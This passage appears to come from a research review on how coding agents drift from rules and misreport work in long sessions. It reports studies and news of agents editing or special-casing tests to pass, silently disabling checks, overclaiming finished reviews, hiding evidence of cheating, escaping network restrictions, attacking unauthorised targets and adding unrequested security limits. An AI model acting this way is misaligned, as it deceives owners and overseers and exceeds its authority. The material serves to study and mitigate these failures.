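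Compaction can also stop the work entirely, which an owner would at least notice. In StaminaBench, two of the weaker models tried to use tools while OpenCode, one of the surrounding programs, was compacting the session. OpenCode treated this as an error and stopped, which ended 8 of 20 scenarios with Nemotron Super and 5 of 20 with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

### Early mistakes as a foundation

An agent's mistakes become part of the material it works from. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was rebuilding gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. Around its fifth turn, the agent correctly read in the documentation which inputs a function for number sequences should take, but then wrote the function with the wrong ones. Over the next 140 turns, it reorganised that part of the program five times and repeated the error each time, without rereading the documentation.

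*SlopCodeBench* (2026) is broader than that single run and has agents extend their own programs stage by stage. No combination of model and settings passed every stage of any problem, and the cost of each stage rose without making the results more correct. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 Python projects used for comparison. These results are consistent with early mistakes making later work harder, but the later stages may simply be harder themselves.

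A fairer test would give an agent the same late request twice, once starting from its own earlier work and once from a correct version. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests both situations with 26 tasks and 13 agents. Its two headline scores still can't be compared directly, because the agent gets four attempts when working from its own code and one when starting from the correct version.

Agents can recover from early mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover because error messages and other feedback reveal them. StaminaBench shows how much the feedback matters. GLM-5, running in OpenCode, passed an average of 4.5 turns when its first failure ended the scenario. With two retries per turn and a detailed account of each failed test, it passed 57.0. When it was told only that some tests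 had failed, it passed 10.7. For Qwen3.5-122B, withholding the details cut the average from 39.4 turns to 2.8.

A non-expert owner who types "it still doesn't work" gives the agent the less detailed kind of feedback. "I booked the small digger twice for 3 May and the app accepted both" is closer to the detailed kind, and the owner can write it without knowing any code. But the benchmark ran a full set of tests after every turn, whereas the owner will only report what they happen to try. They may miss a wrong weekend price, which produces no error message for the agent to act on.

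### Why the session logs rarely show lost context

Logs of ordinary developer sessions seem at first to contradict this. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of episodes to lost context, while 36.49% carry the catch-all label "instruction-following failure".

The two labels are hard to tell apart from the log alone. If the hire firm's agent ignores the refund rule late in the day, the log contains the rule, the wrong button and the owner's complaint. It would look much the same whether compaction had removed the rule, the model had given it too little weight, or the agent would have ignored it at the start of the day too. Labelling a failure as lost context requires further evidence, such as the agent asking again about something the user has already settled. The labels for causes were also among the less reliable ones.

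If every case under the residual label were due to lost context, the share would be about 41% instead of 4.30%. That is the upper limit for those two labels, and it is surely far too high, because agents also break rules for reasons unrelated to length, such as the number of rules or their own default habits. The logs don't show where in that range the true share lies.

The developers' sessions were also shorter, typically three to five messages, compared with about 60 requests in the SLUMP study and up to 100 in StaminaBench. Length may well cause few of the problems in a typical developer's session and many more in an owner's week-long conversation about one app, so the logs and the experiments do not conflict. The logs are, however, evidence against the idea that visible forgetting is developers' main complaint.

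To settle the question, researchers would need a comparison like the one Arike's team made with their trading agent. They would have to test the same rule early and late in otherwise similar sessions and record what was in the context window each time.

### Reminders, and training on reminders

Repeating the rule during the work helped only slightly in experiments by Luo and colleagues. Reminders raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved from 36.6% to 39.2%, averaged over three collections of programming problems. The gain was small partly because the model acted on only 45.8% of the reminders. Reminders tied to the next step usually helped more than general ones that stayed in view throughout, but using both worked best.

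For the hire firm, this suggests repeating the refund rule in the message that asks for a change to the refund screen, instead of pasting all five rules into every message. The owner has fewer chances to intervene than the mechanism in the experiment, which could do so after any tool result, because the owner can usually send a message only once the agent has finished.

Ding and colleagues found that inserting one short exchange brought back the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured. Their control exchanges suggest that part of this effect came from the interruption itself, regardless of its content. These findings are not enough to assume that a model will return as easily to a rule it has broken.

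On-Policy Reminder Distillation (OPRD) is meant to train a model to work without the reminders. The model first attempts a task without any. If the result passes the tests, training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. If it fails, a second copy of the model gets reminders based on what went wrong and goes through the same attempt, estimating at each point what it would have written next. Training then moves the first copy towards those choices.

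The full procedure raised the average share of tasks solved from 36.6% to 47.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 44.4% to 55.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. For the smaller model, two preparatory rounds of training contributed 5.0 of the 11.3 points, and OPRD itself contributed the other 6.3. Errors on the 200 diagnostic tasks fell from 446 to 222. Both models are small and Qwen3.6 has since followed their generation. Each task was a single request with at most 200 agent steps, so the results don't show whether the training would keep an agent to an owner's rule over weeks of changing requests. Owners also cannot apply the training themselves and would have to rely on the companies that make the models.

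### A written specification and shorter sessions

There is better evidence for keeping a written record outside the conversation, although the systems tested did much more than keep a page of notes. Besides ProjectGuard, they include the system in *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has the agent record its current problem, decisions, unfinished work, and the connections it has found between files. The system gives the agent a short brief, searches for code that a change may affect, sends reminders, and sometimes starts a separate session to look for things the agent has overlooked.

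The team tested it on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model but no longer the newest Sonnet. On chains of related changes to a project, the share of chains completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, which could mean only one more chain out of 17. Results improved more on checks that the agent had also updated related files and documentation, from 87.0% to 95.4%. On a set of successive bugs, the agent fixed 39.5%, up from 35.1%, but it also broke 23 things that had worked before, up from 16. Even with better records, it is not safe to skip retesting the old parts of an app. The team tested the whole package together, so these results can't show how much of the gain came from the records.

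The low-tech version for the hire firm is one page in plain English. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rewriting settled decisions, constraints and definitions into one coherent specification, with a list of open questions. If the owner only adds to the page, it will eventually contradict itself. When the owner decides that a weekend counts as one day, for example, that rule should replace the old one about daily charges. The page gives the agent roughly what the full paper gave it in the SLUMP study, but neither ProjectGuard nor StateHarness relied on a page written by a non-expert owner.

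Once the page is up to date, the owner can start a new session from it. This may help because a long session still contains the old plan, and the agent may go on editing files it chose under that plan. There is little experimental evidence that restarting helps. ProjectGuard started new sessions, but always together with its records and briefs, so the separate effect of the restarts is unknown. Restarting also has a drawback. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same task, those with the real session history used their tools more accurately, which the researchers attributed to useful task details in the history.

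A new session also starts from the existing code. If the price calculator still charges three days for a weekend, the agent may assume that is the intended behaviour, even in a new conversation. The owner can therefore ask the agent to list the differences between the app and the page before it changes anything. The list is still the agent's own report, but the owner can check each price on it by making a booking.

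## Why agents break rules and corrections they have received

The hire firm's agent can break one of the five rules even ten minutes into a session, when all five are in the context window word for word and it has no earlier mistakes to build on.

Agents break rules partly because they have many to keep. If an agent keeps each rule 95% of the time (an assumed figure), and breaking one doesn't affect its chance of breaking another, its chance of keeping all *n* rules is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 77% for five rules and 60% for ten. To keep all ten 95% of the time, it would have to keep each one 99.5% of the time.

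Real breaches are not independent. If an agent keeps each of five rules in 95% of jobs, it could keep the whole list in anywhere from 75% of jobs, if it never breaks two rules in the same job, to 95%, if it breaks all five in the same jobs. Adding a rule may also change how well the agent keeps the others, which matters more. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested every combination of three additions to a coding prompt: a required output format, an assigned persona and a sense of urgency. In some models, additions that did no harm alone did great damage together. The GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and the format requirement helped o3-mini. All of these models are old and none of the additions was a business rule, but the result is a reason to test rules together rather than test each one alone and multiply the results.

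### Technical requirements and broken features

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured what happens as agents are given more requirements. They had agents build the server for a website where people post articles and comment on them. A formal specification fixed the 19 operations the server had to perform, and only the instructions on how to build it varied.

In the simplest tasks, the agent only had to use a named web framework, a ready-made base for web software. The researchers made harder tasks by adding one to three requirements: arrange the code in four separate layers, store the data in a particular database, and reach that database through a particular library. With eight frameworks, this made 80 tasks. A test program sent 32 requests to each finished server and made 291 checks on the replies. Other programs checked whether the code met the requirements,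 and a run that broke any of them scored zero.

Eight combinations of model and surrounding program passed more than half the checks at the simplest level. With all three requirements added, their average fell by 30 points, from about 78% to 49%. Naming a database lowered scores by 14 or 19 points, depending on the database, and requiring the four layers lowered them by 9. The library made no clear difference. Scores did not always fall steadily, as GPT-5.2 dropped from 78% to 27% with two added requirements but scored 48% with three. The researchers advise caution about the exact size of the decline, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

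Despite the term "constraint decay", the agents mostly built the software in the required way but got its features wrong. Without the zero scores for broken requirements, the average drop would still have been 28 points. Dente and colleagues also classified the failed runs of two models. Broken requirements accounted for 1% of the 194 failures with Qwen3-Coder-Next and none of the 28 with MiniMax-M2.5. In about 71% of failures with each model, the server started but behaved wrongly, for example by returning the wrong records from the database.

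Some of this loss must come from the work getting harder, because an agent with no database requirement can store the data more simply. The experiment cannot separate the effect of harder work from the effect of more requirements. For another 20 tasks, the researchers took existing projects that already followed such conventions, removed some features, and asked agents to rebuild them. GPT-5.2 completed 50% or 55% of these tasks, depending on the surrounding program, and the other models completed between 13% and 48%. There was no version of these projects without the conventions, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty the conventions caused.

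These are requirements that professional engineers set. The hire firm's rules concern tax, bookings and refunds, and its app needs a database whether or not the owner mentions one. The finding is still a reason not to paste a developer's list of technical preferences into the request, because each item may stop a feature from working and the owner cannot tell whether it helped.

### Most rules kept, seldom all of them

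*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested obedience more directly. It gave agents instructions from several places at once, including the system prompt (the tool maker's own instructions), the user's message, files in the project and notes saved from earlier work. Annotators wrote 72 tasks and used a model to expand them to 217. A reference agent did each task 16 times, and GPT-5.1 turned the instructions that came up into yes-or-no checks, which people reviewed. This produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task. A logger recorded every step the tested models took, and three models judged each check. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also tested, but the researchers found no sign that they favoured themselves.

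Each of the eight tested models passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, did best on both measures.

Opus 4.5 kept all 33 rules in 28% of tasks. If it had broken rules independently at its average rate, that figure would have been below 1%, or about 8% if only half the checks applied in a typical task. Its breaches must therefore have been concentrated in some of the tasks. If the same is true of an owner's app, finding one broken rule is a good reason to check the others straight away.

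The all-or-nothing figure is probably too low, however, because it is very sensitive to errors by the judges, so the average per check is safer to use. If a judge wrongly failed one check in twenty, an agent that followed all 33 rules would get a perfect mark in only 18% of tasks. On a sample of about 200 checks, two human experts agreed with each other 91% of the time and with the AI judge 81.5% of the time.

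OctoBench's two main scores both measure rule-following, so they show a gap between keeping most rules and keeping all of them, rather than the gap the paper describes between solving a task and following the rules. *VISTA* (2026), which had agents build web apps from designs, comes closer to showing which rules agents skip. The agents used the required technologies but often left out prescribed steps. The instructions required them to look at a screenshot of the design before writing each page and to compare each finished page with the design. In 44.5% of runs there was no record of the agent opening any screenshot, and in 73.0% the comparison was missing.

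This suggests that a constraint on the process, such as "ask before adding a paid service", protects the hire firm less than a constraint on the result, such as "prices include tax".

Agents also have to choose when two instructions conflict. OctoBench includes 32 extra tasks with one planted contradiction each. When the user's message contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the message in 67% to 96% of cases. When the message contradicted the system prompt, the split was much closer to even. The hire firm might keep its rule about paid services in a project file. If the owner then types "get text reminders working today", the agent may treat the message as permission to sign up for a service, and the owner may not notice that the message conflicts with the rule.

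### Rules that go against the agent's habits

Some rules require behaviour that an agent's training has made unlikely. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent worked through 12 requests in a small software project, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The pairs were usefulness against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security.

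The researchers tested each pair in both directions. In one direction, for example, the rule required the agent to write passwords into the code to make testing easier, and in the other it forbade this. They also tested each version with and without pressure from comments in the project's files that argued against the rule. They ran each version ten times, for a total of 360 runs. A program searched the code for signs that the agent had broken the rule.

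GPT-5 mini gave the clearest result. One rule required it to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. Under pressure, it broke this rule in more and more runs, reaching all ten runs by the ninth request. Another rule required it to pass on user records without anonymising them, under an authorised data agreement. It followed this rule when there was no pressure but broke it almost every time under pressure. When the rules favoured security instead, the same kind of pressure had little effect.

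Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without pressure, but it did give way on the rules about passwords and anonymisation. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest failure was in the opposite direction from the other two. It dropped a rule to anonymise records when it was under pressure to make the data more useful. It mentioned this in its messages to the user, so someone reading them could have caught it.

Saebo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that the models hold some values more strongly than others. They did not examine how the models were trained, so the link to training is an inference, though a reasonable one. It is harder to say why violations increased over the 12 requests, because by the end the agents had both a longer history and more exposure to arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the password rule more often over time even without pressure, but a second check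 found no sign that they had planned to, so they may have just been bad at following the rule. The projects were small, and the rules forced agents to choose between two options, a choice they could often avoid in real work.

Many of these departures were towards safer software, and an owner might welcome some of them. Suppose the hire firm wants its counter tablet to stay logged in all day, but the agent adds a login screen that appears every ten minutes. The agent may be right about security, but it should raise the concern and let the owner decide.

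### Settling for less in order to finish

An agent may also drop part of a requirement because the rest is enough to finish the job. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that hit an error caused by mismatched data types. It switched off the check that was producing the error, left a note to fix it later and did not tell the user. In another case, an agent changed core configuration files after the user had told it not to modify any existing code, and the system would no longer start.

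*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which the agent thinks of a design that meets the requirement but settles for a weaker one. In the paper's example, the agent had to write a function that repaired the faulty fields in a record and left the good ones alone. It considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite good fields. Its code passed 67 of 69 tests. For the hire firm, a similar choice could produce an import that fills in missing phone numbers but occasionally replaces a correct address.

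Asking the agent to review its work may not help, because it has already accepted the weaker design and does not treat it as a mistake. In the paper's remedy, the agent reports its choice before writing any code, as if advising someone else, and then reconsiders it. The final code in the example passed all 69 tests, but one example is little evidence of how often this works. An owner can try a version of the remedy by asking the agent, before it starts, which parts of the request its plan would only partly meet.

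### Corrections that change nothing

An owner who sees an agent break a rule will normally correct it and expect it to follow the correction. In *Fact Brief*, a consultant's account prompted by bugs on his own website, Brinsa (2026) distinguishes an agent that never tests a user's suggestion from one that acknowledges the user but carries on with its plan. An agent may have good reason to reject an owner's guess about what caused a bug, but it has no such reason to reject a decision that is the owner's to make, such as counting a weekend as one day.

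Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied whether corrections carry over to later work. In 32 very long sessions with coding agents, they found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. They then wrote 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. The task prompts left out the users' preferences, and six models got access to them in different ways.

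| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that looked up past corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The full list of rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit criteria and a checker | 70.1% |

The agents failed to follow nearly half of the preferences even when given the full list. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plans, then ignored it in the work they delivered. Others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Cutting the list down to the relevant rules did not help, so too many rules cannot be the main explanation for these failures. The agents did better when Zhou and colleagues stated how to tell whether each rule had been kept and had a separate checker apply those criteria during the work. The diagnostic is small, and both changes were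 made at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

An agent may break a correction because the old instruction is still in its context window. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models short texts in which one sentence placed a meeting on Thursday and the next corrected it to Monday. The old day still influenced how likely the models were to produce each answer, though this does not mean that they gave the wrong day. In six of the models, part of that influence came through the later text, including the correction itself. The finding suggests that an agent told "weekends count as one day, not three" is still influenced to some extent by the "three".

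A model's own earlier answer can have a similar influence. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that in long conversations, models' final answers were usually very similar to the answers just before them, even when those earlier answers were wrong. If the agent has built an invoice screen that charges for three days, the next version of the screen may keep that charge.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual stubbornness" for keeping an old answer when new information calls for a different one. The researchers tested five open models on 300 factual questions, some with a passage that supported a new answer, some with a user insisting on a wrong one, and some with both. In one comparison, an unmodified model given both chose the passage's answer 44.0% of the time and the user's answer 22.5% of the time. Otherwise, it kept its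 original answer or gave another wrong one.

These results do not transfer easily to an owner's corrections. The passages were deliberately false, so a "stubborn" model was often factually correct. He and colleagues also wanted models to resist a user who offers no evidence. That is sensible for a question of fact, but the hire firm's owner does not have to give the agent evidence for a decision about weekend prices. Developers still cannot simply train models to give way more often, because, as the study shows, a model that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones.

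Even precise corrections have limited effect. OctoBench took tasks in which a model had broken some rules, listed the failed checks in the user's message and had the model try again. Across four models, the share of tasks that passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but only to between 35% and 46%. Some of the remaining failures could be judging errors.

Owners without technical training will rarely give precise corrections. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares messages from real users with those from the simulated users that researchers often use instead. One real user wrote "it got hit with a problem fix it" and, several messages later, said that the program was not compatible. The simulated users diagnosed the fault in the code and told the agent how to fix it. Studies with simulated users may therefore make corrections look more effective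 than they would be from someone who cannot read code.

The effect of feedback also depends on the model. *RealCLI* (2026) gave several models the same scripted feedback inside Claude Code. Some did better with the feedback than without it, and others did worse, although the script ran about equally well for all of them. The difference seems to come mainly from how each model worked the feedback into what it was already doing.

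### What training rewards

Training may reward working code more reliably than obedience, which would explain much of this behaviour. Tang and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the growing share of broken constraints in developers' logs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. If an agent adds a paid service without asking and its code passes the tests, training that scores only the tests will strengthen everything it did, including its failure to ask.

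Indirect evidence supports the first half of this argument, that ordinary scores can miss broken rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an AI airline booking agent that cancelled a reservation but skipped the required step of fetching the records again to confirm the change. It still got a perfect score, because the database ended up in the right state. Zhou and colleagues found that, on one set of tasks with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke between 39% and 100% of the users' preferences, depending on its memory system. Its task score stayed between 76.7 and 78.5, so a developer looking only at that score would have seen almost no difference.

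The second half, that such scores taught the models to break rules, remains a hypothesis. The agents' behavior in *VISTA* is consistent with it. They kept the rules about which technologies to use, where a breach would show in the product, but skipped the checking steps, where it would not. However, an agent chooses its technologies once and has to remember the checks on every page, which could also explain the pattern. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward one only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and keeping the rules, and compare how they behave under new rules.

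### OpenAI's long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes some of these problems in one of the company's most capable systems, an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

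OpenAI notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The risk accumulates over steps as it does over rules. If each step carried a 0.1% risk of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one would be 3% over 30 steps and 26% over 300, even though the agent became no less obedient.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of behaviour. The model was due in October in both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

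According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less likely to stop before completing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. This is the most direct sign so far that a model can become more likely to finish its task and more likely to overstep at the same time, although it doesn't show that one caused the other. All the press accounts are based on a single *Wall Street Journal* report, and none gives figures from the tests.

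OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The plan implies that OpenAI thinks rewards can improve the behaviour, but it does not establish that earlier rewards caused the problem.

On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was still in training was supposed to work offline, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

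The best figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model may have detected signs that it was in a simulation, which could have affected its behaviour, and the tasks were very different from work on a booking app.

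In some runs, the agent recognized that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, the agent attacked targets that were not on the list of permitted ones, even though its instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. An owner who adds such a rule may therefore not prevent this behavior.

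## When the agent reports work as done that is not

An owner who cannot prevent every breach might at least hope that the agent will report any that occur in its closing message. That message is often the owner's only account of anything the screen doesn't show, such as whether the agent left the customer records alone.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took one work report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, so the users were again developers. They compared each report's claims with the commands and results that came before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that these records contradicted or did not support.

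A report usually makes about six claims that someone could check, and the false one may be trivial, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the work was bad. It does include false claims that users didn't notice. In the logs that Tang's team studied, developers objected to an inaccurate self-report about 18 times per 100 sessions. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that even developers leave many false claims unchallenged.

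### Real work, overstated results

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. It had usually done something real, such as editing a file or passing a test, but claimed more than it had evidence for.

Some agents reported success without running a check that could confirm it. One rebuilt a plugin, started it with a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung the next time the user tried it. Another raised the limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. A third reported that a new version of a live website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check result came from the old version.

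Others called a partial result complete. An agent asked to turn text boxes into drop-down menus changed one form, left the other text boxes on the same page unchanged, and reported that all the changes were in place. At the hire firm, the agent might report that "only managers can now issue refunds" after changing only one of the two refund screens.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes *OverclaimBench*, a test that measures this second form directly. The researchers gave agents five review jobs, such as checking a billing program for security faults or turning a backlog of tasks into a plan. Each job named a collection of files to review, small enough to fit in the model's context window. The request also asked the agent to say how it had chosen what to cover. A program then worked out from the record which files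 the agent had seen. It counted a whole file as seen if a single line unique to that file had been shown to the model.

Even by that generous measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The table gives results for five of the twelve models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Saw part of every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
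|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

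These rates are probably higher than an owner would see on ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues built large, tangled collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The agents were reviewing files, whereas an owner mostly asks for something to be built. The nearest case at the hire firm would be a request to check all of last year's bookings for missing tax, where a tidy summary could easily cover only half of them.

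### Rules reported as kept

An agent can also break a rule and report having followed it. Tang and colleagues found a broken constraint in 27.56% of the inaccurate self-reports in their logs, or about 1,000 episodes. In these cases, the agent typically reported meeting a condition the developer had set, although the log showed a missing file or a limit it had ignored.

That overlap is lower than one might expect, given that broken constraints appear in 38% of all episodes. In the logs, false reports and broken constraints are not especially likely to occur together. This may be partly because the labelling instructions favoured few labels per episode, which lowers every overlap. About 16% of episodes with a broken constraint also included an inaccurate report.

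This is still the worst combination for an owner. If the agent breaks the rule about paid services and then writes that it added none, the owner won't find out until the credit-card statement arrives. Nothing in the logs suggests that the problem will fade soon, since the share of inaccurate reports was, if anything, growing up to April 2026. Tang's team could not determine a cause for nearly half of the inaccurate reports.

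### Tests that pass without the task being done

Owners may feel safer when the agent reports that all tests pass. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected value. An agent that cannot get the right result can still make the test pass by changing the expected value.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat on tests by giving them tasks that no honest solution could pass. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken the specification.

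GPT-5 passed 76% of repair jobs in real software projects when one test expected a wrong answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9% of small, self-contained puzzles in which one test expected a wrong answer. Newer models have since replaced all eight that the researchers tested.

The agents passed the tests in several ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests despite the instruction. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as code that detected the exact test and returned the result it required. Suppose the hire firm's test books the small mixer twice for 3 May. An agent could write code that refuses a second booking for that mixer on that date and accepts every other double booking. The test would pass, and so would the owner's own check if they happened to try the same booking.

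These percentages describe what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. But an owner can create an impossible task by accident, for example by asking that a weekend count as one day and supplying a sample invoice that charges a weekend as three days.

The wording of the request made a large difference on the puzzles. When the researchers told GPT-5 to stop if it found a faulty test, instead of just asking it to pass every test, its cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1%. On the repair jobs, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the job by flagging it for a person helped much more, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the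 normal tasks.

Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on normal repair jobs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on contradictory jobs from 33% to 38%. An owner who keeps typing "still failing, try again" may be encouraging cheating in the same way.

Anthropic has run a similar test on newer models. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Mythos Preview on 37.5%. (A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities and risks.) When told not to cheat, the models did so on 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The problems may differ from Zhong's, so these rates can't be compared with GPT-5's to measure progress.

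### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

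In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Its estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

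| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The test's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so the highest figure is far outside the test's range. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

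METR also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found these incidents and passed them on. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

A booking app is very different from METR's tasks, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The result matters to owners mainly because it shows that "task completed" means little by itself. Specialists with full records of each run had to decide what counted as completing the task, and their decision changed the score more than twentyfold.

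### Improvement in recent system cards

Some newer models report failures much more honestly in their makers' tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes honesty in agent work as "markedly improved" and says the model was much less likely than any earlier one to keep quiet about flawed code.

The company's later card for Fable 5 includes a test of this, in which the model must summarise the record of a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that goes through the card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. That is a large improvement on a task very close to what an owner needs the agent to do.

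Yet Fable 5 also falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures are written in the record the model has just read, whereas in OverclaimBench the model has to report that it never opened a file, after doing long and tedious work itself. An owner might therefore expect a recent model to mention a failed test, but be more doubtful when it claims to have checked everything.

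Anthropic also tested its own models, and in its card for Opus 4.8 it reported "concerning hints" that the model recognised tests and reasoned about how its output would be graded. The company thought the effect on behaviour was modest. Not every new model has been an improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models, since it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it described its work to users.

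OpenAI's experience with an older model, o3, suggests why the problem has lasted. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its own actions to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, whether or not they were. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews that the later GPT-5.6 models produced in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have worked for tasks that are plainly impossible but not for tasks that are just long.

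### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

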